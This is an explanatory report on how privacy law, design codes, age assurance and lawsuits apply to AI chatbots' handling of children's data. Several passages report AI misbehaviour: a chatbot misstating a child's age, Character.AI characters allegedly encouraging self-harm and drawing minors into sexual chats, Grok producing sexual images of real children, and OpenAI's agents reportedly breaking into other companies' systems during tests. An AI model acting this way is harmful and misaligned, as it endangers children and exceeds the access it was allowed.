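The idea of a separate code for AI is a few years old. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Informing Age-Appropriate AI*, compared three general frameworks for AI with three on children's rights in the digital world, one of which was the UK Code. They found ten shared principles, but the AI frameworks contained little about children. They then reviewed 188 papers on AI systems for children and found that most of the designs addressed only a few of the ten. They also used UNICEF's distinction between systems designed for children, systems that children use and systems that merely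 affect them. The UK Code deals with the first two groups but not the third, which includes the girl in her uncle's photograph.

5Rights' *Children & AI Design Code*, published in March 2025, covers all three, because it applies to AI systems that "impact children". It addresses every stage of a system's life, from planning through data selection, development, release and monitoring to retirement. A developer that followed it would have to think about children before scraping school websites and before publishing a model's weights, two decisions that the UK Code barely affects. But the code is voluntary, and until regulators adopt it as a standard, as 5Rights hopes they will, a developer can ignore it without legal risk.

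EPIC's model law for US states is stricter than the UK Code in how it treats users. It would count a service as likely to be accessed by minors if they made up at least 2% of its audience. Companies could not reuse data for a new purpose or keep data they don't need for the feature in use. These protections would apply to everybody, and only adults who ask for the riskier treatment and pass an age check could give them up. Training a model on people's chats would normally count as a new purpose, so a teenager could not agree to it, whereas a teenager in Britain can turn on a setting that allows it.

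EPIC's draft also deals with inferences more directly than COPPA. Its definition of personal data includes "derived data", meaning inferences, predictions and conclusions about a minor. When a young person or a parent asks a company to delete an account, the company must also delete the derived data within 15 days. If it had saved a note that a child probably has asthma, it would have to delete both the note and the photograph the note was based on.

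The draft does less for children who aren't users. Its privacy settings apply to minors using the service. Its location rule bars companies from showing a minor's whereabouts to "any other user" by default, which assumes the minor is a user too. The draft also excludes most publicly available information, so a developer could probably go on scraping a school's public web page. The exclusion doesn't cover profiles compiled from public sources or data made by combining public and personal information, so an agent that matched the uncle's picture with the school's website would create personal data under the draft. EPIC wrote the draft in separable parts so that the rest could survive if a court struck one down.

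### Canada, Australia and the UK's next codes

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the final version of its *Children's privacy code* (2026) on 20 October 2026 as guidance on how organisations should handle children's personal information online. It covers services directed at children and those that children are likely to access. Much of it overlaps with the UK Code, including high-privacy defaults, impact assessments, data minimisation and the avoidance of profiling. Unlike the UK Code, it also lists prohibited practices. The UK's Information Commissioner introduced the British standards as flexible ones that "do not ban or specifically prescribe". The Canadian list includes deceptive design and data practices that "introduce or amplify privacy harms". That phrase might apply more readily than a rule about settings to a chatbot disclosing a child's school.

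In 2024, Australia's Parliament amended the Privacy Act to require a Children's Online Privacy Code, which the privacy regulator must put in place by 10 December 2026. The Act already counts an opinion about an identifiable person as personal information, whether or not it is true. The Australian regulator should therefore find it easier than the FTC to treat a model's guess about a child as personal information, although the code will mainly cover services that children are likely to use.

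In the UK, the ICO has not yet revised the Children's Code to reflect the 2025 Act, and it must lay any revision before Parliament. It is preparing a statutory code on AI, required by regulations passed in May 2026, that will include good practice on children's data. Another code, on technology in schools, awaits secondary legislation, according to A&O Shearman. The AI code is the most likely place for the ICO to say whether a high-privacy default applies to what a model infers as well as to what a company collects.

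## Can a provider protect children without working out who is a child?

High-privacy defaults for children's accounts only work if the company knows which accounts belong to children. Most duties under COPPA and the design codes also begin when a provider knows, or ought to know, that it is dealing with a child. Providers can ask for a date of birth, check identity documents, or estimate age from a face, a voice or a conversation, and regulators call all of these age assurance. Children can lie about their date of birth, and few nine-year-olds have identity documents to hand, which leaves estimation. An estimated age is itself an inference about a child, and to find the children a company must also estimate the ages of its adult users.

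### When a provider has to know

| Rule | When duties towards a child begin |
|---|---|
| COPPA, service aimed mainly at children | At once, for every visitor |
| COPPA, mixed-audience service | When a visitor gives an age under 13 or a check finds one |
| COPPA, general service | When the company actually knows that a user is under 13 |
| UK Children's Code | When children are likely to use the service; the provider establishes ages or applies the Code to everyone |
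| UK GDPR, service with a minimum age | As soon as it processes an under-age child's data, because it generally has no lawful ground to do so |
| EU Digital Services Act, online platforms open to minors | From the start, but the platform need not process extra data to find out who is a minor |

COPPA gives a general service a reason not to check users' ages, because a check may supply the actual knowledge that triggers the law's duties. The FTC's February 2026 COPPA policy statement on age checks gives the example of a general service whose check identifies a user as 11, which the FTC considers actual knowledge. The FTC also counts tools that infer age from behaviour as age checks, along with face scans and identity documents. An inferred age can therefore trigger all of COPPA's duties, although the FTC has never settled whether that age is itself personal information.

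It is less clear whether a chatbot's passing guess would count as actual knowledge of a child's age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company has actual knowledge whenever a child states her age in a chat or writes something that reveals it indirectly. The FTC guidance it cites says only that a company "may be considered" to know when a child announces her age in certain circumstances. Typing "I am nine" is close to entering a date of birth on a sign-up form, but it is much harder to say that a company knows a child's age because its model could have guessed it if asked. Some state laws also cover companies that wilfully disregard a user's age.

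UK law gives companies less reason to avoid checking ages. Ofcom and the ICO's joint statement *Age Assurance* (March 2026) says that a company with a minimum age must keep younger children out, and that asking for a date of birth is not enough. For the children it does admit, the Code lets the company either establish ages or protect everyone. A company that protects everyone should still act on any age information it holds.

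So a chatbot with a minimum age of 13 can't satisfy the ICO merely by giving every user a child's settings, because it would still be processing younger children's data without a lawful ground. That was one of the failings that led to the Reddit and Imgur fines. The provider could drop the minimum age and make the service suitable for small children, but it would still need a lawful ground for processing their data. *Open letter to social media and video sharing platforms*, also from March 2026, lists facial age estimation, digital identity and one-time photo matching as methods the ICO expects companies to consider. The ICO wrote to platforms, not chatbot companies, but its reasoning about lawful grounds applies to any service with a minimum age.

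The EU is less demanding. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues explain in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) that European Commission guidelines encourage effective age checks for high-risk services such as pornography and gambling, but don't make them a general legal duty. They also identify an unresolved circular problem in the GDPR. A company that checks ages online may need a parent's consent to process a young child's data, but it can't tell whether it needs consent until it has checked.

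### The FTC's exception for age checks

COPPA contained the same circle, since a ten-year-old's face scan is personal information from a child. The FTC's policy statement deals with it by promising not to act against a general or mixed-audience service that collects personal information without parental consent in order to determine a user's age. The commissioners approved it by 2–0 on 25 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Won’t Bring Privacy Cases Over Age Verification Tech* (2026). It doesn't limit the kinds of data a company may collect, so a selfie, a passport or a record of behaviour could qualify. The company must meet six conditions:

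- It uses and discloses the information only to check age.
- It shares the information only with companies it has taken reasonable steps to vet, and obtains their written assurances on security, use and deletion.
- It deletes the information promptly after the check.
- It tells parents and children in its privacy policy what it collects for the check.
- It has reasonable security.
- It takes reasonable steps to establish that the method is likely to be reasonably accurate.

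It must also comply with COPPA in every other respect. Services aimed mainly at children can't use the exception.

The exception suits a selfie better than a conversation. A chatbot company collects messages to answer them, so it can't claim to use them only for checking age. The company behind a general chatbot may not need the exception for messages, because it has no duty to seek a parent's consent until it predicts that a particular user is a child. From then on, it must get that consent or stop collecting the child's data.

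The FTC can withdraw its promise, which does not mention state attorneys general, who can enforce COPPA themselves. The FTC intends to review the COPPA Rule's treatment of age checks, but it had not proposed any amendments when the law firm Keller and Heckman wrote *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting Age Verification Technology*. The FTC also did not put a figure on "reasonably accurate". Stewart and colleagues found that none of the American, British or EU rules they reviewed set an acceptable error rate, so they had to choose their own.

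### How chatbot companies estimate age

OpenAI predicts whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use the chatbot and how long the account has existed. Its prediction can override the date of birth the user gave. If it predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT switches to a teenage version with less violent and sexual content and no advertising. An adult moved to this version by mistake can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

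OpenAI has not published the system's error rates. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If both figures are right, it would treat about 12 million minors as adults. OpenAI postponed a planned "adult mode" that would have relied on the system. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version, but no rate for that error seems to be public. The system is also designed to identify users under 18, whereas COPPA and OpenAI's minimum age depend on whether a user is under 13.

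Error rates for estimating age from faces are better documented, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial age estimators. In October 2024 the most accurate entry for ages 13 to 16, from the age-checking company Yoti, was off by 1.88 years on average, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. It placed only 57% of that group correctly, and wrongly put 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 in the older group. Lueks and colleagues report that in NIST's 2024 tests no algorithm came within a year of the true age for more than 35% of 13-year-olds. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) cites other research in which accuracy fell most sharply in adolescence, where the legal age limits lie. Software with a small average error can therefore still mistake a large share of teenagers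 for adults.

Shops deal with this uncertainty by leaving a margin. A seller of alcohol asks anyone who looks under 25 for identification, although the legal age is 18. NIST runs a similar "Challenge 25" test. In its May 2025 update, the best algorithm wrongly passed 1.7% of the under-age faces, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The same kind of margin above 13 would include most teenagers, who would then have to prove their age, often without any document that shows it.

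The reliability of voice-based age estimates also depends on how a product uses them. Stewart and colleagues asked Gemini whether each of 28 young children was over 13, repeating the question 27 times per child with different background noise. It wrongly answered yes only 6.1% of the time, but it did so at least once for 67.9% of the children, so a child who can retry an age check will often get through.

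The error rate also depends heavily on how a product treats refusals. On one set of short clips, OpenAI's older audio model judged children to be over 13 in 42.5% of the answers it gave, but it often gave no answer. The error rate falls to 14.7% if the product treats those unanswered cases as children and rises to 80.1% if it treats them as adults. Asking the model for both an age and a yes-or-no answer, and admitting only users who passed both checks, cut the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve tests. Even then, 23.6% of the children in one test passed at least once when they could retry.

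### Chatbots that recognise a child and carry on

Figueira and colleagues tested whether chatbots act on what children tell them. They ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. No child took part. Instead, the researchers wrote messages as if from children of 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, and others as if from teenagers and adults. Some of the children's messages stated an age, a birthday or a school year, while others only hinted at the child's age through a sum or a favourite television programme. After each message, the researchers asked the chatbot how old it thought the user was. They ended every experiment by requesting a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot had blocked the user.

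| What the chatbot had to go on | Share of estimates that were correctly under 13 |
|---|---|
| A stated age, birthday or school year, in a separate chat | 93% |
| The same, later in a longer chat | 99% |
| One hint | 19% |
| Six hints in the same chat | 42% |

The hints worked far better for small children. After a single hint, half of the estimates put the 5-year-old under 13, but only 3% put the 11-year-old under 13. Even after six hints, only one estimate in 15 did so for the 11-year-old. Chatbot use is already common at age 11.

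None of the chatbots blocked a child, although all five companies' policies barred under-13s except on Google's supervised accounts. In 720 experiments with a child's messages, only two replies suggested involving an adult, and neither mentioned parental consent. In one chat, ChatGPT worked out from a birthday that the user was 5, then insisted that the user was 16. Meta AI often wrote in a childish style while estimating the user's age as well above 13.

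The researchers call this "willful ignorance" and suspect deliberate design, but the evidence for intent is weaker than the evidence for inaction. A model can match a child's style without estimating an age, much as one adjusted its answers in Arif, Borah and Mihalcea's study of children's questions. The researchers also used the chatbots without logging in, so a system like OpenAI's, which relies on account history, had little data to use.

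Blocking users who seem to be under 13 would have been easy to add. Figueira and colleagues gave Gemini 3 written instructions to keep estimating the user's age and end the chat once it was confident the user was under 13. It stopped 59 of 60 chats in which a child stated her age, but only 6 of 72 in which it had a single hint of the child's age, all 6 with the 5-year-old. The researchers did not test how many adults such a system would block in real use.

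### How often a flagged user is a child

The share of adults an age test wrongly flags matters because most users of a general chatbot are adults. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 1,000 users and 50 of them are children. Its age test catches 90% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 45 | 5 | 50 |
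| Adults | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| Everyone | about 93 | about 907 | 1,000 |

Only about half of the flagged users are children, because 5% of the many adults is roughly as many people as 90% of the few children. If 200 of the 1,000 users were children, as they might be on a homework service, the same test would flag 180 children and 40 adults, so about four in five flagged users would be children. If only 10 were children, about five in six flagged users would be adults.

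Published accuracy figures can mislead for this reason. In the benchmark of Chinese dialogues by Zhang and colleagues, the best system found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it flagged were minors. But half of the speakers in the test were minors, so it wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. Among 1,000 users with 50 minors, the same error rates would produce about 45 correct flags and 59 wrong ones. The adults in the benchmark were designed to resemble teenagers, so ordinary adults would probably trigger fewer mistakes, but the dialogues were synthetic and nobody has measured how often the system wrongly flags real adults.

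A test whose flags are wrong half the time may be good enough, depending on what the provider does with the flagged accounts. Putting 48 adults on safer settings does little harm if they can easily reverse it. Closing their accounts and deleting their data would be much worse. It is also doubtful that a company "actually knows" a user is under 13 when half of its flags are wrong. The FTC's example of a check that identifies an 11-year-old doesn't address how certain the check must be.

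A company can use the flag to decide whom to check more carefully. In the invented example, 93 people instead of 1,000 would have to show a face or a document, and the flag would miss five children. Lueks and colleagues report that some experts favour this limited use. They rate inference from behaviour as weak on its own, because no clear data show how well it works.

### What it costs to keep looking

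When a company infers age from behaviour, users don't have to do anything, an older sibling can't pass the test for a child, and the system can notice when a child starts using an adult's account. But this method works better the more the company knows about everyone, which gives companies a reason to collect the data that privacy law tries to limit. Lueks and colleagues warn that companies may use it as an excuse not to minimise data.

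Guessing users' ages from their online activity also conflicts directly with the Children's Code. Turning memory off by default and keeping data for short periods leave the company with less history for working out whether a user is a child. In a 2024 survey of Australians, only 16% of adults were comfortable with a company tracking their online activity to guess their age, compared with 38% for a face scan or voice print and two-thirds for an identity card.

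An age signal from the device could reduce the need to infer who is a child. California will require operating system makers to provide age brackets by 2027, according to *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026). If a parent enters a child's age when setting up a tablet, a chatbot can learn that the user is under 13 without examining her messages. A general-audience service that received this signal would find it hard to deny actual knowledge that the user is a child. The signal would be wrong whenever a child borrowed a parent's phone, so a company might still want to watch for signs that a user is a child.

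### The child in somebody else's photograph

None of these checks protects the girl at the school gate when her uncle uploads her picture, because even a perfect age check would only confirm that he is an adult. OpenAI's signals all concern the account holder, and the FTC's exception covers checks on "a user's age". Zhang and colleagues designed their system to disregard what a speaker says about other people, so that it doesn't classify a mother who mentions her son's homework as a minor.

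To give the girl special protection, the model would have to estimate her age. Some estimators use the body as well as the face, which helps when a child is turning away or far from the camera. A general-purpose model can also use the uniform and the rucksack. It would usually place a nine-year-old under 18 even if its estimate were off by several years. Teenagers of 16 or 17 are harder to classify, particularly out of uniform.

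Mistakes do less harm here than in an account check. If the model takes a young-looking teacher for a pupil, the uncle gets a vaguer answer about one picture and nobody loses an account. The company can therefore protect anyone who might be a child, even if many of them turn out to be adults. It also doesn't need to keep the estimate. Under the GDPR it would still be processing data about a girl who never used the service, but it would be doing so to protect her, which should count in its favour when it weighs her interests against its own.

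A simpler approach would be for the model to refuse to identify or locate anyone pictured, whatever their age, and some commercial models already come close to this. *MultiPriv* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused a large share of privacy questions about the people in its images, most often when asked to identify someone, while many models with published weights rarely refused.

Instead of refusing, a model can give a less precise answer. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity, before it writes anything, already indicates how exact a location would be appropriate for the picture, even when the model goes on to reveal too much. Their method detects that level and adjusts the activity while the model writes its answer, so that it might name a region instead of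 a street. The girl would get this protection without anyone estimating her age. But the method runs alongside the model, so a stranger using a downloaded copy on his laptop can leave it out.

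## What have authorities done so far about AI models and children's data?

No regulator or court seems to have ordered an AI company to stop its models inferring facts about children. Authorities in Italy, the UK and the US have accused chatbot companies of collecting children's data unlawfully, misleading parents, designing unsafe products or letting models produce harmful material. Few of these actions have led to a final decision, and no court has yet tested the American states' allegations.

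### Italy's fines

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, was the first to act. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika did not check users' ages, and the Garante found that it gave minors unsuitable replies. The Garante also held that Luka could not rely on a contract as its lawful ground for processing data, because minors can't make a contract of that kind. The ICO later used a similar argument against Reddit. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, partly because the age checks it had since added were inadequate, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model.

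At the end of March 2023 the Garante gave OpenAI a similar order, and Italians could not use ChatGPT for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after explaining its use of data more fully, giving people a way to object to training, and beginning to ask users their age. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a lawful ground, and that the lack of age checks had exposed children under 13 to unsuitable answers. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI's European headquarters are now in Ireland, so the Irish regulator would normally lead any new case.

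One of the Garante's objections in 2023 was that ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people, which the Garante treated as inaccurate processing of personal data. This objection came close to addressing inference, but it doesn't apply when the model guesses correctly, and for the girl at the school gate, a correct guess at her school is more dangerous than a wrong one.

### Two British investigations

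The ICO's first case about a chatbot concerned My AI, which Snap added to Snapchat in 2023 using OpenAI's technology. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks before launch, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. The ICO warned that it might make Snap withdraw the chatbot in the UK until the company had assessed the risks properly. Snap rewrote its impact assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO accepted the new version and closed the case without a penalty.

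The case was about missing paperwork. The Children's Code expects that paperwork to cover inferred data, but a company can satisfy the ICO with an assessment without making its model any less able to infer a child's school.

The second British case concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. In early 2026 the ICO and Ofcom both opened investigations after users of Grok turned photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. The people in the photographs may never have used Grok themselves. Ofcom is applying online safety law, while the ICO is asking whether the companies used people's data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards. In the US, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January demanding stronger action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

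A child in one of these images is in a similar legal position to the girl in her uncle's photograph, because in both cases someone else uploaded the picture and the model produced something new about the child. A fake image is invented rather than inferred, and it does obvious harm that a correct guess about the girl's school may not. Still, if the ICO decides that a company needs a lawful ground for what its model produces from a picture someone else uploaded, the same reasoning would apply when a model states where the girl goes to school.

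The ICO has also sought changes from developers without bringing cases. In October 2026 it published a report on changes made by ten developers of general-purpose models. Such changes can protect many people quickly, but they produce no ruling that a parent or another regulator could rely on.

### Inquiries by the FTC and Texas

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots and children. It used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Among other things, it asked how the companies enforce their age limits and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The question about personal information is broad enough to cover what a company infers about a child as well as what the child says. The FTC could use the answers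 as evidence in a case, but it can't use the study itself to order a company to change anything.

Texas has also relied on investigations. In December 2024 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced one into Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, and 14 other companies. It concerned the state's general privacy act and a law that forbids digital services to share or sell a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission. In August 2025 Paxton began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misled children by presenting chatbots as a source of mental-health support. He also objected that the companies promised confidentiality while their terms allowed them to log conversations and use them for advertising and development. A company that infers a child's mood from such a conversation could face the same charge of deception, even if the inference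 doesn't count as personal information.

### Kentucky against Character.AI

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is mostly about harmful output. The state alleges that characters drew minors into sexual conversations, encouraged self-harm and posed as therapists, and that some imitated figures from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*.

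Kentucky also criticizes the company's age checks. In October 2025 the company announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18. The state says a child could still use them by entering a false date of birth, and could change the email address on the account to avoid an earlier tool that sent parents weekly reports.

Three of the five counts concern data:

- **Unfair collection and exploitation of children's data.** Kentucky alleges that characters designed to simulate friendship induced children to disclose their names, ages, preferences, feelings and health. The company then "collected, stored, analyzed, and monetized" the conversations to improve its model and sell subscriptions.
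- **The Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act.** This law treats data collected from a known child under 13 as sensitive and requires parental consent.
- **Privacy protections.** The state relies on its constitution and on two older statutes.

The first of these claims comes closer to inference than any other the states have made. Kentucky says the material the company analysed included "engagement metrics" and "behavioral cues". The company works out such cues from how long a child stays, when she comes back and what keeps her talking, since she doesn't type them herself. But the state objects to the company using this material to train its model and make money. It doesn't allege that the company drew conclusions about a particular child, or that doing so would be unlawful in itself.

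Although the data protection act took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before the state sued, the second count asks only for a declaration that the company's conduct will break the act if it continues, and an order to prevent that. This may be because the act gives companies 30 days to correct a violation after a warning from the attorney general. The word "known" will also make this count harder to win, since Kentucky itself argues that the company doesn't know which of its users are minors.

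The third count looks even weaker. One of the two older statutes covers data breaches and the other covers cloud companies that handle pupils' data for schools, and neither easily fits an entertainment app.

Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, a permanent ban on the practices and repayment of what the company gained from them. The FTC sought the destruction of models in its case over the weight-loss app Kurbo, but Kentucky is not asking the court to make the company destroy models trained on children's conversations. The company could therefore keep those models even if Kentucky won everything it is seeking.

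Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports that a further filing by Kentucky in October gave examples of chatbots advising users to cut, starve or kill themselves. That evidence is likely to dominate any trial. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) mentions no court ruling on the allegations by early December.

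### Florida's use of COPPA

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it the first lawsuit by a state against the company, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Only the fourth of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns children's data. The others concern matters such as dangerous design, negligence and false assurances that ChatGPT is safe.

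The fourth count relies on COPPA, but the state expressly disclaims any federal claim. Breaking any law against unfair practices also breaks Florida's consumer-protection law. The state argues that COPPA is such a law, so each time OpenAI breaks COPPA in Florida, it also breaks Florida law.

This indirect route has practical advantages. Attorneys general can sue under COPPA directly, but only in federal court and after notifying the FTC, and the statute does not list civil penalties among their remedies. Under its own law, Florida can seek up to $10,000 per wilful violation and argue its case before a state judge. The case went to federal court for a time, but a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A Florida state court may therefore be among the first to decide how COPPA applies to a general chatbot.

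Florida alleges that tens of thousands of the state's ChatGPT users are under 13. The state says OpenAI starts collecting data as soon as someone begins a conversation, even without an account, and therefore before a parent could have seen any terms. For users with accounts, ChatGPT's memory feature stores personal details for later conversations. Florida claims that OpenAI has obtained children's ages, locations, recordings and health information in this way, without notifying parents or asking for their consent.

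Florida will find it hardest to prove that OpenAI had the actual knowledge COPPA requires of a general-audience service. The state alleges that OpenAI knows children under 13 use ChatGPT and can get in with a false date of birth. That allegation is about children as a group, so OpenAI can reply that it didn't know that any particular user was under 13.

Florida could strengthen this part of its case by searching OpenAI's records for conversations in which children stated their age. Figueira and colleagues tested chatbots, including ChatGPT, with invented children and found that the chatbots usually recognise such statements and continue the conversation. Florida could also argue that ChatGPT is directed to children, in which case it would not need to prove that OpenAI knew it was dealing with a child. The state says OpenAI aims some functions at minors, but its main example is an advertisement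 about teenagers, whom COPPA does not cover.

If the state succeeds and the court finds one violation for each of, say, 20,000 users under 13 (an invented figure), OpenAI would owe $200 million at the maximum rate. The total could be far higher if the court counted each conversation as a separate violation.

Florida also wants an order that would bar OpenAI from "collecting and processing" data from under-13s until it meets COPPA's requirements for operators, including notifying parents, getting their consent and letting them review the data it holds. To comply, OpenAI would have to find out who is under 13, including among visitors without an account, about whom it has almost no information. Otherwise it would have to stop keeping anything those visitors type. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, EPIC welcomes the case as support for its view that existing privacy laws apply to AI companies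 like any others.

Florida describes two settings that would breach the UK Children's Code on a child's account. ChatGPT uses conversations for training unless the user switches this off, and OpenAI turned memory on by default when it introduced the feature in 2024. Florida presents these settings as background, not as separate violations, because no law it relies on requires high-privacy defaults.

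In its fourth count, Florida alleges that OpenAI collected personal data from children who "have provided the information to ChatGPT". The count doesn't depend on any inference, and the state doesn't mention what ChatGPT might infer from what a child provides, such as a picture showing an inhaler.

### Eight more states

A coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI by mid-June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took their concerns seriously. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. Reuters described the suits as the most significant coordinated action by states against an AI company so far, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

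All eight states allege that ChatGPT has harmed young users and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. They argue that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable and made it seem compassionate so that people would trust it. The states rely on their consumer-protection laws and also claim that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, meaning that it has interfered with rights the whole public shares, such as health and safety.

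Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it, and at times discourages them from telling the same things to parents, friends or the authorities. Florida similarly alleges that people often reveal sensitive details because ChatGPT asks for them. Staab and colleagues showed that a different model could draw out personal details in friendly conversation when instructed to. Arizona would have to show that ChatGPT does this to real teenagers without such an instruction.

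Arkansas makes the fullest privacy claim. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that the state's complaint relies partly on the Arkansas Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act. The state alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long. The act follows COPPA's model but also protects teenagers up to 16, so OpenAI can't answer claims about the teenagers it openly admits by pointing to its minimum age of 13. But the act only took effect on 1 July 2026, about 15 weeks before the state sued, so for earlier conduct Arkansas has to rely on its general law against deceptive trade practices.

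The two privacy allegations are in tension, because a company that keeps less data has less information for judging users' ages. If Arkansas won and OpenAI responded by analysing conversations to improve its age checks, the company would infer more about children.

Montana also accuses OpenAI of collecting minors' data unlawfully. The state's consumer privacy act, which legislators strengthened in 2025 to protect everyone under 18, comes close to covering an inferred location. It restricts the collection of a minor's precise location, which it defines as information "derived from technology" that directly identifies where someone is to within 1,750 feet (533 metres). The definition excludes the content of communications.

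If the girl uploads her school-gate photograph and the model names the school, the state could argue that the model is a technology and has placed her within that distance on weekdays. OpenAI could answer that it collected a photograph, which is the content of a communication, and that a school's name doesn't directly identify where she is at any moment. OpenAI's reading fits the wording better, because legislators were evidently thinking of phones that report their position.

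| State and defendant | Whose data | What the state objects to | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, Character.AI | Children, especially under 13 | Drawing out disclosures and training on them | Consumer-protection law, data protection act, privacy statutes |
| Florida, OpenAI | Children under 13 | Collecting without notice or parental consent | Consumer-protection law, with COPPA as the standard |
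| Arkansas, OpenAI | Children and teenagers | Missing age checks and long retention | Children's and teens' privacy act |
| Arizona, OpenAI | Teenagers | Encouraging them to confide in the chatbot | Consumer-protection law |

Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that harmed an older or disabled person, repayments to users, and damages. The eight states are asking for court orders to change how ChatGPT works and for data to be deleted. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) also reports that they want financial penalties and court-imposed safeguards.

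Several of the states' demands do not concern children. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during tests in the summer, Arkansas asked the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show they are safe. In September, Florida asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT while its case proceeds. These demands threaten OpenAI's business far more than the privacy claims do, so they may take up most of the argument in court and in any negotiation.

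OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that no system is perfect. This addresses the safety claims but not the data claims. In court, OpenAI will probably also rely on its minimum age and its age-prediction system, although that system's records could make it harder to claim it didn't know a user was a child.

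The suits are at an early stage. The Arkansas Attorney General's *News Releases* list the filing on 14 October and no further developments in the case by 3 December.

### What a win for the states would settle

If Florida won on its fourth count, the court would have decided that a company offering a general chatbot can know enough about its users under 13 to owe them COPPA's duties, even though it officially bans them, and that a state can enforce those duties through its own law. COPPA forbids states to impose inconsistent liability, but a federal appeals court held in 2022, in a case against Google, that it allows state claims that match its requirements. Other chatbot companies with a minimum age of 13 would have to take such a ruling seriously, although it wouldn't bind courts elsewhere or the FTC.

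The ruling would still not settle whether a fact a model infers is personal information. Courts normally decide only the questions the parties raise, and Florida's questions concern only information children provided. A judge might remark that the memory feature stores the model's conclusions as well as quotations, but later courts could ignore the remark.

Evidence from the lawsuits may be more useful on this point than the rulings. The states can demand documents from the companies before trial, which might include the notes ChatGPT has saved in children's accounts. Nobody outside OpenAI can now say how many of those notes record what a child said and how many record guesses, such as that a child seems lonely or probably has divorced parents. If the states found many guesses, they could amend their complaints and ask a court to rule on those guesses.

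Kentucky's unfairness claim could also cover inferences about children, because consumer-protection law doesn't depend on COPPA's definition of personal information. A court could find it unfair to analyse children's emotional cues for profit without deciding whether the company had collected those cues "from" the child. Deception claims don't depend on COPPA's definition either. If a company tells parents that it uses a child's messages only to reply to the child, and then saves conclusions about the child's health, the state can sue over the false statement. A company could protect itself by promising less, though Kentucky also argues that hiding an important use of children's data is deceptive even without a promise.

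These theories do little to protect children who don't use the service. The girl in her uncle's photograph is not OpenAI's customer and has not read or relied on anything the company said. Under the test Florida cites, a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is unethical or substantially harms consumers. It is doubtful that she is a consumer of a chatbot she has never opened. Public nuisance law protects everyone, but a court would have to decide that the public has a right not to have an AI model guess things about them. No state has argued for such a right. None of the privacy claims the states have described concerns children's pictures scraped from the web for training, or models that people download and run themselves.

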